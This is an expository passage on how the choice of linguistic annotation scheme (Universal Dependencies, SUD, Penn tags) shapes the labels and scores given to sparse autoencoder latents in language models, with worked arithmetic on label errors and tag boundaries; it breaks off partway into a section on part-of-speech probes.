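# How the choice of linguistic annotation scheme biases interpretations of learned features

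## Sparse autoencoders, treebanks and how one is used to describe the other

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and predicts the next word from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers encode. Since 2023 one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. One unit of the dictionary is a latent. (Many papers say "feature", but linguists already use that word for properties such as number and tense.)

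The latents of a sparse autoencoder have no labels, so someone has to work out what the text that activates each one has in common. When the pattern looks grammatical, people usually borrow labels that linguists have already given to words, such as noun, auxiliary or subject. These labels come from a treebank, a corpus in which every sentence has a grammatical analysis, or from software trained on one. Treebank builders had to make choices that other linguists reject, and they also made mistakes. Interpretations become biased when a latent's description inherits those choices and mistakes and readers treat them as facts about the model.

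### What a sparse autoencoder does

SAEs became popular because neurons are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, with each neuron contributing to many directions. SAEs are meant to recover these directions.

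Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of activations at one token (a word or a piece of a word). The encoder gives latent $i$ the activation

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After training, most latents sit at exactly zero on any given token, and the few non-zero values make up the sparse code. The decoder adds together the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active latents, each scaled by its activation:

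$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, a dictionary larger than the activation vector could just copy its input, and we would learn nothing from it. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

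Later designs mostly change how SAEs achieve sparsity. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active per token, BatchTopK SAEs fix the total across a batch of tokens instead, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent stays off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the common objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. Neither term of the objective refers to grammar, and ordinary SAEs are trained without part-of-speech tags or syntax trees.

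### Treebanks, taggers and parsers

Most treebanks in this literature follow Universal Dependencies (UD), a cross-linguistic scheme that links content words directly and attaches function words to them. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes treebanks for 90 languages. Each word has a lemma (its dictionary form), one of 17 part-of-speech tags and a set of grammatical features, such as singular number or past tense. Every word in a sentence except one, the root, is also linked to another word, its head. Each link has one of 37 relation labels, such as "nominal subject", and the links together form a tree.

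The labels and attachment rules make up the annotation scheme, and the theory behind a scheme is its formalism. Gold labels are those that human annotators made or checked. Because gold labels are expensive, researchers also train software to label text. A tagger assigns parts of speech, and a parser assigns heads and relations. The labels these tools produce are called parser labels if no one has checked them.

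Two scores measure a parser against gold trees. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share that receive both the right head and the right relation label. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) reports an average UAS of 89.9 and LAS of 86.5 for parsers trained on UD treebanks of 13 languages, so about one word in ten had the wrong head.

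Both scores presuppose that the gold tree is the right tree, and linguists disagree about that even for simple sentences.

### One sentence, two trees

Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, proposed an alternative to UD in which function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries are heads. Rules can convert one scheme into the other. Kulmizev and colleagues compare the two on the sentence *the dog has chased the cat from the room*. The table gives both analyses, with each word's part-of-speech tag in UD and in the older Penn Treebank tagset for English.

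| Word | Penn tag | UD tag | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | DT | DET | dog (det) | dog (det) |
| dog | NN | NOUN | chased (nsubj) | has (subj) |
| has | VBZ | AUX | chased (aux) | root |
| chased | VBN | VERB | root | has (comp:aux) |
| the | DT | DET | cat (det) | cat (det) |
| cat | NN | NOUN | chased (obj) | chased (comp:obj) |
| from | IN | ADP | room (case) | chased (udep) |
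| the | DT | DET | room (det) | room (det) |
| room | NN | NOUN | chased (obl) | from (comp:obj) |

Five of the nine words have different heads in UD and SUD. In UD, the main verb *chased* is the root, and both *dog* and *has* depend on it. In SUD, the auxiliary *has* is the root, with the subject *dog* and the complement *chased* as its dependents. UD also attaches *room* directly to *chased* and treats *from* as a case marker on *room*, whereas in SUD *from* depends on *chased* and *room* depends on *from*.

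A flawless SUD tree would get a UAS of 4/9, or 44%, if scored against the UD tree as gold. Its LAS would be 3/9, because the object has the same head in both trees but a different relation label. Disagreement that arises because two sources follow different rules, not because either contains an error, is called scheme mismatch.

The trees also differ in shape. The longest path down from the root has two links in UD (*chased*, *room*, *from*) and four in SUD (*has*, *chased*, *from*, *room*, *the*). Across a whole English treebank, Kulmizev and colleagues found an average height of 3.48 for UD and 5.11 for SUD. The average distance between a word and its head is instead smaller in SUD, at 2.94 compared with 3.13 in UD. Depth and distance in the tree are therefore different quantities under the two schemes, which is relevant to Kulmizev and colleagues' finding that they could recover UD trees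 more accurately than SUD trees from two language models for most of the 13 languages.

UD treats content words as heads to make languages comparable. Nivre and colleagues give the example of a phrase that takes a preposition in English and Swedish but a case ending in Czech. If the noun attaches directly to the verb, all three languages have the same link. UD's guidelines, *Syntax*, acknowledge that this choice is "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar". They treat function words as more like word endings, and do not regard their links to content words as dependencies in the narrow sense.

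SUD uses an older test, in which the head of a phrase is the word that determines where the phrase can occur. *Mary slept* is a sentence but *To Mary slept* is not, so *to Mary* has a different distribution from *Mary*, and Gerdes and colleagues conclude that *Mary* cannot be the head of *to Mary*. *Boy* and *the boy* also differ in distribution, which leads some syntacticians to make the determiner the head of the noun phrase, but SUD, like UD, keeps determiners as dependents.

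UD and SUD differ little in the information they record, at least in a well-studied language. Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2021), in *Starting a new treebank?*, converted a French treebank of 400,220 dependencies from UD to SUD and back, which changed 90 of them. Converting from SUD to UD and back changed 6,231, or 1.6%, mostly because UD flattens the internal structure of idioms. (An earlier round trip from UD, using generic rules on 122 treebanks, had a median LAS of 94.1.) Some of the conversion is guesswork, because UD deliberately does not record whether a phrase like *from the room* is an argument of the verb or an optional modifier, while the 2018 rules for SUD attach arguments to the main verb and modifiers to the auxiliary. The label "udep" in the table, for "underspecified dependency", marks phrases for which this distinction is missing.

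Part-of-speech tags raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Penn tags sort verbs by form, so *has* is VBZ, a third person singular present verb, in both *has chased* and *has a cat*. UD separates the two uses. According to Universal Dependencies' *AUX*, the English auxiliaries include the Penn modals (*can*, *will* and so on) and uses of *be*, *have*, *do* and *get* that Penn tags as regular verbs. The Penn tag IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, which UD divides into ADP and SCONJ. Universal Dependencies' *Tagset conversion tables to universal tags and features* notes that for a word with both uses, the UD tag can be determined only from the syntactic context. Universal Dependencies' *Tagset en::penn* converts from tags alone, so it turns VBZ into VERB and mislabels *has* in the example sentence, where it should be AUX.

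### From activations to a name

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a typical method for work with gold labels. Their text was GUM, an English UD treebank of 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens from academic writing, blogs, legal documents, news and other genres. They ran the raw sentences through the language model LLaMA-3-8B, took the activations at layer 30, and passed each vector through an SAE with 131,072 latents. For every token, they recorded which latents fired and how strongly.

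Language models read subwords, which may be whole words or fragments, while UD annotates syntactic words, so the next step is to align the two. Bondielli and colleagues matched them by character position. A subword that starts at character $s$ and ends at $e$ belongs to a treebank word running from $t_{\text{start}}$ to $t_{\text{end}}$ if $s < t_{\text{end}}$ and $e > t_{\text{start}}$. Where several subwords overlapped one word, they used only the leftmost, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging might dilute the signal. As a result, a latent that fires only on a suffix can be missing from the data. Contractions pose the opposite problem, because one stretch of text can carry two tags. For example, UD analyses French *au* as two words, the preposition *à* and the article *le*.

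Even after perfect alignment, an annotation can depend on words the model has not yet processed. The annotator who tagged *has* as an auxiliary had read the whole sentence. At that point, a left-to-right model has processed only *the dog has*, and the next words could just as well be *a bone*, which would make *has* a main verb.

With latents and labels on the same words, comparison is a matter of counting. Let $A$ be the set of words on which a latent is active and $C$ the set of words with a given label. Then

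$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's activity that falls on tokens with the label, and recall is the share of tokens with the label on which the latent fires. F1 is high only when both are high. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* counts 1,013 auxiliaries in one small English treebank, including 166 forms of *have*. Another 65 forms of *have* are main verbs. A latent that fired on every form of *have* and on nothing else would, as an "auxiliary" latent, have a precision of 166/231, or 0.72, a recall of 166/1,013, or 0.16, and an F1 of 0.27. Against all the Penn verb tags taken together, the same latent would have a precision of 1, because Penn has no separate category for auxiliary *have*.

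Researchers can compute such scores for every pairing of latent and label and keep the best. Another option is a probe, a small supervised classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Probes usually work on the dense activations, before any SAE. Bondielli and colleagues instead trained one probe per UD tag on the sparse codes, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and ranked the latents by the size of their positive weights. (They found that the tags correspond to groups of latents, with a good deal of overlap, and rarely to single ones.)

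The analyst has the most freedom in the last step, naming the latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on a large share of all tokens. It compares their activations with the tags in 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, an early tagged corpus of American English, after merging similar tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns. None of the merged categories predicted the latents' firing well. A second merger put nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class, "meaningful words", and the AUC rose to about 0.8 for many latents in early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The finding is reasonable, but the category was created because the existing ones did not fit, and another tagset, with different categories to merge, might have led to another name.

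Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a latent description as a hypothesis about when the latent will fire. They rate hand-picked examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen text as better, and correct predictions on hard negatives, which resemble the target but lack the property, as better still. The advice is sound, but the choice of hard negatives may depend on the annotation scheme. Main-verb *have* is an obvious hard negative for an "auxiliary" latent to a researcher who works with UD tags, because they separate it from auxiliary *have*. Penn tags do not mark this distinction.

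### Where the labels enter and what they bring

Analysts apply the treebank's labels only after the dictionary has been learned. If they replace UD with SUD, or UD tags with Penn tags, every latent still fires on the same tokens at the same strength. The change affects which latents they shortlist, what they name them and how well the latents score.

Unlike SAEs, probes are trained on labels, so the annotation scheme shapes their weights. Much of the evidence about formalisms comes from probes on dense activations and applies only partly to SAE latents. The ranking by Bondielli and colleagues falls in between, because it uses weights that depend on UD to sort latents that were learned without it. The choice of SAE can also depend on the scheme, if an analyst trains several and keeps the one that agrees best with a treebank. The argument that SAEs learn without labels does not cover variants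 that add a classification task to training.

At the most basic level, a description can inherit the annotation scheme's set of categories. A latent that fires on *has* in the example sentence could be labelled an auxiliary latent (UD tags), a third person singular present latent (Penn tags) or a latent for the root of the sentence (SUD trees). Each label is correct under its scheme's rules, so more careful annotation would not help to choose between them.

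Gold labels can also contain errors, because annotators make mistakes and some labels began as the output of a program. For English, Universal Dependencies' *POS and Morphology* explains that a script derived the UD tags from Penn tags "with very limited hand correction". Trees can also be converted by rule, and *All Roads Lead to UD* (2019) sets out nearly 100 rules for turning Stanford dependencies, a forerunner of UD, into UD. Human mistakes tend to be scattered, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time its conditions hold, and a regular mistake can look like a grammatical pattern that some latent matches or misses. It is also not always clear whether an annotation is an error or a convention. In *more obvious than in Mesoamerica*, English UD treebanks attach the *than* phrase to *obvious*. Gerdes and colleagues (2021) call this erroneous and would attach it to *more*, but a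 defender of the treebanks could call it a rule.

Parser labels introduce further errors when the text has no gold analysis. Researchers are tempted to use such text because treebanks are small. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would appear only two or three times in all of GUM, too few for a useful estimate of precision, whereas a parser can label any amount of text. But a parser trained on a treebank reproduces the treebank's categories and probably its regular mistakes. It also adds its own mistakes, which tend to multiply under domain shift, when the text is unlike the parser's training data. Hand-checking a sample of the parser's output on the text being studied will expose the parser's own mistakes, but it won't reveal the influence of the scheme's categories if the checker follows the same guidelines.

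## The conceptual argument and its arithmetic

Suppose a latent fires on nearly every word that UD tags as an adposition (ADP, which in English mostly means a preposition) and on few other words. This result supports only the claim that the latent's activations coincide with the annotators' category on the tested text. It doesn't establish that the model has a category of adpositions, because several different internal categories could produce the same match, and another tagset might fit the latent just as well. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one description. Running the same comparison on more text would measure the match more precisely but wouldn't show which description is correct.

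### Matching a scheme and using it

Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, a critical review of research on syntax in language models, point out that nobody observes syntactic structure directly. The trees in a treebank are one theory's representation of it, so conclusions that rest on those trees hold only if the representation is right. They ask whether a high UAS on some treebank implies that a model encodes those trees, or whether researchers could decode other linguistically plausible trees about as accurately. As an example, they cite Kulmizev and colleagues' comparison of UD and SUD, in which the schemes scored about the same on some treebanks and very differently on others. They attribute the gaps to interactions among tree shape, probe, tokenization and morphology, which make it hard to interpret a preference for UD as a fact about the model alone.

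In a sharper case from the same review, Sinha and colleagues (2021) pre-trained the language model RoBERTa on text with shuffled words, and a standard probe still decoded dependency trees from its representations with considerable accuracy. The probe had some success even on a baseline trained on words resampled individually. These models did not rely on ordinary English word order to predict words, yet their activations matched the trees. Word identity probably explains much of this. For example, a probe can predict from the word *the* alone that its head is a noun a little to the right.

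Part of this worry applies only to probes, which can learn a grammatical task from their labelled training data. Kulmizev and Nivre cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose probes recovered properties such as verb tense from models that had seen no variation in that property during pre-training. An SAE latent cannot learn the task this way. But picking the best match out of 131,072 latents is still a mild form of fitting, and the point about word identity applies fully to latents. A latent that responds to a list of common prepositions will match ADP well, because many words nearly always take the same tag.

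*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) distinguishes between whether single neurons match an annotation and whether the model uses them. Single neurons are closer to latents than a whole probe is. The paper ranks neurons in multilingual BERT by their relevance to 13 morphological attributes from UD, in nine languages. Compared with existing probe-based rankings, a ranking made without a probe tended to favour neurons that the model was using. In some cases, a deliberately poor ranking gave higher probe accuracy than a good one. These results are a reason to be cautious about ranking latents by probe weights, as Bondielli and colleagues did, although latents in a sparse code may be less prone to this problem than neurons.

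Kulmizev and Nivre also warn against confusing syntactic structure with the devices that a language uses to signal it, such as prepositions and case endings. A latent that fires on *from* in *chased the cat from the room* matches one of these devices, but its ADP score has no bearing on whether the model treats *from the room* as a modifier of *chased*.

Other things being equal, they prefer methods that do not assume a particular representation, and they advise extra care with automatically parsed text, because parsing errors can mislead even when the scheme is sound. But they think giving up syntactic representations altogether would deprive researchers of some results that no other method can provide.

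### What "represents" could mean

Researchers often say that a model represents phrase structures or dependency graphs. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that it is unclear what this claim means, a problem that arises before any question about which annotation scheme is right. Some readings make the claim trivially true, others make it trivially false, and a useful reading in between is hard to find.

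The claim that a model "represents adpositions" is true of almost any competent model if it means only that someone could recover the ADP tag from the model's activations. In that sense, the raw text represents adpositions too. The claim is false of every transformer if it means that the model attaches a symbol to each adposition, as a treebank file does, because a transformer's activations are lists of numbers.

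*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, describes a possible middle position. An internal state represents something if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system relies on that information in later processing. Comparing activations with treebank labels tests the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions change in the expected way.

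Meeting both conditions does not always determine what a state represents. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a neural state in a frog that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. The state might represent flies and misrepresent bees, or it might represent flies-or-bees and misrepresent neither. A latent that fires on prepositions and also on subordinating conjunctions (SCONJ in UD, words such as *although*) is ambiguous in the same way. It could be an adposition detector that makes errors or an adposition-or-conjunction detector that makes none.

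Philosophers usually try to settle such cases by appeal to function, holding that a state represents whatever it was selected to detect. Evolution does the selecting in a frog, and training does it in a language model. This approach helps with at least some words. UD tags *before* as ADP in *she left before lunch* and as SCONJ in *she left before we ate*. When a left-to-right model reaches *before*, it has processed the same three words in both sentences, so its activations are identical and every latent has the same value. Training therefore cannot have selected a latent for telling the two uses apart at that position, but it could well have selected one for predicting that either a noun phrase or a clause comes next. The disjunctive reading thus seems better for *before*, and the firings that a UD score counts as errors are not errors. Words such as *of* and *although* are different because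 a model can tell them apart by their spelling.

Philosophers disagree about whether a capacity for error is one of the criteria for representation. Harding (2023) includes it as one of three, along with information and use, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. The dispute affects how we read precision, because an analyst needs a standard for what the latent is supposed to detect before calling a firing a false positive. The treebank supplies a standard for tagging the word, but applying that standard to the latent requires a further argument.

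### The case for treebank labels

Linguists largely grouped words into classes by where the words can occur, and a language model learns from the same evidence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, credits the linguist Zellig Harris with proposing in 1954 that words appearing in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Networks trained to predict words from their contexts, or contexts from words, give similar vectors to words with similar meanings and syntactic roles. Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, describes word embeddings as models of the paradigmatic axis, which in structural linguistics is the set of words that could fill a given slot. A part of speech is roughly a set of words that can fill the same slots, so we should expect a latent to match a tag well if linguists and training both picked up the same regularity.

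Tests that use no treebank labels also show that models pick up grammatical regularities. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, including results on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the 11 studies with results for each phenomenon, median scores were above 85% for three kinds of agreement and below 75% for phenomena closer to meaning, such as quantifiers and the binding of pronouns. BLiMP is not free of theory, because linguists chose the phenomena, but speakers can reject *the keys to the cabinet is on the table* without taking a position on whether auxiliaries are heads.

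In their review, Graichen and colleagues also found that research concentrates on English, on BERT, and on phenomena that are easy to study with current tools, such as part of speech and agreement. The long record of good matches therefore partly reflects where labels were available, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

Another defence is that the choice of scheme matters little if rules can convert one scheme into another. A researcher who finds a latent for the root in UD can describe it in SUD terms as a latent for the last verb in a chain of auxiliaries, or for the root if there is no auxiliary. Both descriptions cover the same tokens. The schemes would then be like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it would be pointless to argue about which one the model "really" uses. This is largely right for UD and SUD, at least for claims about which words a latent fires on, since converting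 the French treebank from one to the other and back left it almost unchanged.

Translating findings between schemes works less well for claims about quantities. In the example sentence from the previous section, *room* is one link below the root in UD and three in SUD. If a latent's activation rises with depth in UD trees, expressing that finding in SUD requires an awkward calculation over parts of the tree, and a researcher who started from SUD would probably never have looked for it.

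The defence also weakens as formalisms grow further apart. Kulmizev and Nivre describe conversion between frameworks such as phrase structure and dependency grammar as usually heuristic and lossy, and conclude that their representations are, strictly speaking, not commensurable. UD does not encode phases, the stretches of structure that Chomsky's Minimalist Program treats as units. *Probing Minimalist Phase Structure in LLMs* (2026) notes that UD-based probing therefore cannot reveal whether models encode them. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, uses sentences that have identical dependency parses and differ only in a constituency-based analysis. In both cases the dependency annotation cannot express the difference, so a latent that tracked it would look unexplained.

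Even a perfect translation between schemes leaves open whether a description in the model's own terms would mention main verbs or the ends of auxiliary chains. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal state causally explains its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. Otherwise equivalent descriptions could then differ in how well they fit the model's causal structure. If one state handled both prepositions and conjunctions, damage to it should impair both, and a description that put them in a single category would be better. But this evidence comes from interventions, not from matching features to labels, so Budding's defence of tacit knowledge is compatible with the underdetermination argument. A good match is decent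 evidence that the model has found something real where schemes agree, as they do that *dog* is a noun, but it cannot settle which scheme better describes the model where they disagree.

### One latent, two tagsets

An invented example shows how much a category boundary can affect a score. Suppose 10,000 tokens of English contain 1,000 adpositions and 200 subordinating conjunctions. A latent fires on 950 of the adpositions, 190 of the conjunctions and 60 other tokens, or 1,200 in all. The Penn tag IN covers both classes, and for now we treat it as exactly their union.

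| Label | Tokens with the label | Tokens on which the latent fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1,000 | 950 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| SCONJ | 200 | 190 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| IN | 1,200 | 1,140 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A researcher using UD tags would correctly report an imprecise adposition latent, since about one firing in five falls outside the category, while one using Penn tags would also be correct to report an excellent latent for IN.

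Even a perfect detector of IN could not do well against ADP. If a share $s$ of a category belongs to a narrower one, a latent that fires exactly on the broad category has precision $s$ and recall 1 against the narrow one, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 1{,}000/1{,}200$, the ceiling is 0.91. A perfect detector of ADP would also score 0.91 against IN, this time because of low recall, and a researcher using Penn tags might call it an incomplete preposition latent.

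The firing rate in each class is more informative than any of the F1 scores. The latent fires on 95% of adpositions, 95% of conjunctions and 0.7% of everything else. If it were an adposition detector with random leaks, it would fire on conjunctions about as rarely as on other words. The rates show that UD splits a group that the latent treats as one. Penn tags could not have revealed this, because an analyst can merge ADP and SCONJ but has no way to split IN without going back to the sentences. It is therefore safer to start from the finer labels and report what happens when they are merged. (Bondielli and colleagues did observe overlap between ADP and SCONJ latents, as the next section describes.)

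This example simplifies the real tag boundaries. Penn's original guidelines give *to* its own tag, TO, both as a preposition and as an infinitive marker, and they tag particles such as *up* in *give up* as RP. English UD treebanks tag the preposition *to* and these particles as ADP. Some later corpora with Penn-style tags moved the preposition *to* into IN, so "Penn tags" can refer to different sets of boundaries. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 adpositions lie outside IN for these reasons, and the latent fires on 95 of them. IN now has 1,100 members, and the latent fires on 1,045 of them. Its precision against IN falls to 0.87 and its F1 to 0.91. Penn still fits better than UD, but the simplification inflated the earlier 0.95.

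### What label errors do to the scores

So far every label has been correct under its own scheme. In the next case, some labels are wrong, but the latent fires on exactly the words in the category. The category makes up a share $p$ of all words. A share $b$ of its members lack the label, and a share $a$ of non-members have it by mistake.

Among $N$ words, the latent fires on $pN$. Of these, $p(1-b)N$ carry the label, which gives

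$$\text{apparent precision} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p} = 1-b$$

The labelled words consist of the $p(1-b)N$ true members and another $(1-p)aN$ words that should not be there. The latent fires only on the true members, so

$$\text{apparent recall} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.02$, $b = 0.1$ and $a = 0.01$, a sample of 10,000 words contains 200 members, of which 180 have the label, and another 98 words have it wrongly. A flawless latent, which fires on exactly the 200 members, therefore has an apparent precision of 0.90 (180/200) and an apparent recall of 0.65 (180/278). Its F1 is only 0.75, even though the labels are correct for 98.8% of words.

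Rare categories are affected most, because the wrongly labelled words come from the many words outside the category. In the table, only $p$ changes; $a$ and $b$ are fixed.

| Share of words in the category | Accuracy of the labels | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.2% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 98.8% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.2% | 99.0% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

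The labels become slightly more accurate down the table while the score of a perfect latent collapses. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since few taggers would put a rare label on 1% of all other words. If wrong inclusions were only as numerous as omissions, apparent recall would be $1-b$ at any prevalence. The quantity to check is therefore the number of wrong inclusions relative to the size of the category, which the overall accuracy of a tagger or parser does not reveal. (Measured error rates come in the section on parser evaluations.)

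These formulas hold for a perfect latent however the errors are distributed. For an imperfect latent, the distribution matters. Call errors random if, among members and among non-members, they are as common where the latent fires as where it does not. Let $\pi$ be the latent's true precision, $r$ the share of members on which it fires, $f$ the share of non-members on which it fires, and $\lambda$ the share of labelled words that are true members (the same fraction as the apparent recall above). Then

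$$\text{apparent precision} = \pi(1-b)+(1-\pi)a, \qquad \text{apparent recall} = \lambda r+(1-\lambda)f$$

Apparent recall is lower than true recall when the latent fires more often on members than on non-members. Apparent precision is lower than true precision when $\pi$ exceeds $a/(a+b)$, which is 0.09 with the values used above. An analyst who ignores random errors will therefore underrate any reasonably good latent.

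Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose a crude tagger labels *that* as a conjunction whenever it comes directly after a verb. In a 10,000-word text, *that* is a conjunction 100 times. Eighty of these follow a verb, as in *she said that he left*, and twenty do not, as in *the claim that he left*. *That* is also a pronoun directly after a verb twenty times, as in *she said that yesterday*. The tagger therefore makes 40 mistakes. Measured against its labels, a latent that fires on exactly the 100 conjunctions would score lower than one that fires on every *that* directly after a verb.

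| Latent fires on | F1, correct labels | F1, random errors at the same rates | F1, the tagger's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *that* as a conjunction | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *that* directly after a verb | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The latent that tracks the surface cue gets a perfect score because the tagger relies on the same cue, and it overtakes the latent that tracks the grammatical category. An analyst searching the dictionary for the best match would select it and call it a subordinating conjunction latent, and 99.6% accuracy would not reveal the problem. Real taggers are much better than this one, but they also learn from surface patterns.

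Errors also cluster by construction. Kulmizev and Nivre cite Rimell and colleagues' (2009) finding that parsers with good overall scores could have near-zero accuracy on some unbounded dependencies, in which a word is linked to a distant position, as in *what did she say that he saw*. For a latent specific to such a construction, $b$ would be close to 1 and apparent precision close to 0, so the analyst would most likely discard it.

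### Why one of two equivalent schemes can be easier to match

If rules convert UD trees to SUD trees and back without loss, a model's activations carry the same amount of information about both. Formally, $I(R;Y) = I(R;g(Y))$ for activations $R$, labels $Y$ and any reversible conversion $g$. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) goes further and argues that contextual representations contain the same information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Mutual information therefore cannot rank equivalent schemes or distinguish a model from its input.

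Researchers do find differences between schemes, because no probe extracts all the information. *Conditional probing* (2021) works with usable information, which depends on a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that a probe in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without them. A conversion that is trivial for a computer program may be impossible for every probe in $\mathcal{V}$. Linear probes, which apply a threshold to a weighted sum of activations, are one such family. Probes that apply a threshold to a single latent are a far smaller one.

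Roots provide an example. Take simple sentences with one clause and at most one auxiliary. The UD root is the main verb. The SUD root is the auxiliary if there is one, and otherwise the main verb. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for main verbs, a latent for auxiliaries and a latent that stays on once an auxiliary has appeared earlier in the clause, each with value 0 or 1. The main-verb latent matches UD roots perfectly. If 40% of the sentences have an auxiliary, it matches SUD roots with an F1 of only 0.60, and no other latent in the dictionary matches them better. A linear probe can still find every SUD root:

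$$\text{main verb} + \text{auxiliary} - \text{earlier auxiliary} > 0.5$$

In *the dog has chased the cat*, the sum is 1 at *has* and 0 at *chased*. In *the dog chased the cat*, it is 1 at *chased*. The linear probe would find no difference between the schemes, but a search for single latents would favour UD by a large margin. With a different dictionary that had a single latent for finite verbs instead, the search would favour SUD by the same margin. The result reflects something about how the dictionary divides up the activations, so it does not show that the model contains UD roots and lacks SUD roots.

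Linear probes also fail on some conversions. If a label applies when exactly one of two latents is active, no weighted sum of the two latents with a single threshold can reproduce it, even though two labels, one for each latent, would record the same information.

The choice of probe and metric can matter as much as the choice of scheme. Williams, Valvoda and colleagues, in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe, which reads trees from distances between vectors, with a more traditional parser that had the same lightweight parameterisation. On a metric that counts correct links but ignores which word in each link is the head, the parser did better in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better on a second, less common metric. Ignoring direction also hides part of the difference between UD and SUD. In the example sentence, a correct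 SUD tree shares six of its eight links (75%) with the UD tree if direction is ignored, but its UAS, which counts direction, is 44%.

UD and SUD also carry the same information only for whole sentences, whereas latents fire on single tokens. At *has* in *the dog has*, the SUD root is already settled, but the UD root depends on words that a left-to-right model has not yet processed. Scoring latents against both sets of roots might therefore show a difference that comes from the order in which the model receives the words, even if the model is not biased toward either analysis.

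## Direct tests: sparse latents scored against treebank labels

Few studies have scored the latents of a sparse autoencoder against a treebank word by word. The most detailed test so far seems to be by Bondielli and colleagues, who asked whether each UD part of speech corresponds to a single latent in LLaMA-3-8B. They found that most tags correspond to overlapping groups of latents, but this result depends partly on where UD draws the lines between word classes.

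### How many latents a part of speech needs

The researchers used one probe for each of UD's 17 tags. The probes could draw on 130,246 latents, nearly the whole dictionary. Despite the penalty on weights, 10,043 latents had non-zero weight in the noun probe, 6,511 in the adposition probe, and 645 in the probe for coordinating conjunctions (CCONJ, words such as *and*).

Many of these latents probably contribute very little. To find a core group for each tag, the researchers ranked the latents by positive weight and went down the list until at least one of them fired on 95% of the words with the tag. For a tag $c$, the coverage of the top $k$ latents is

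$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires on } t\big]$$

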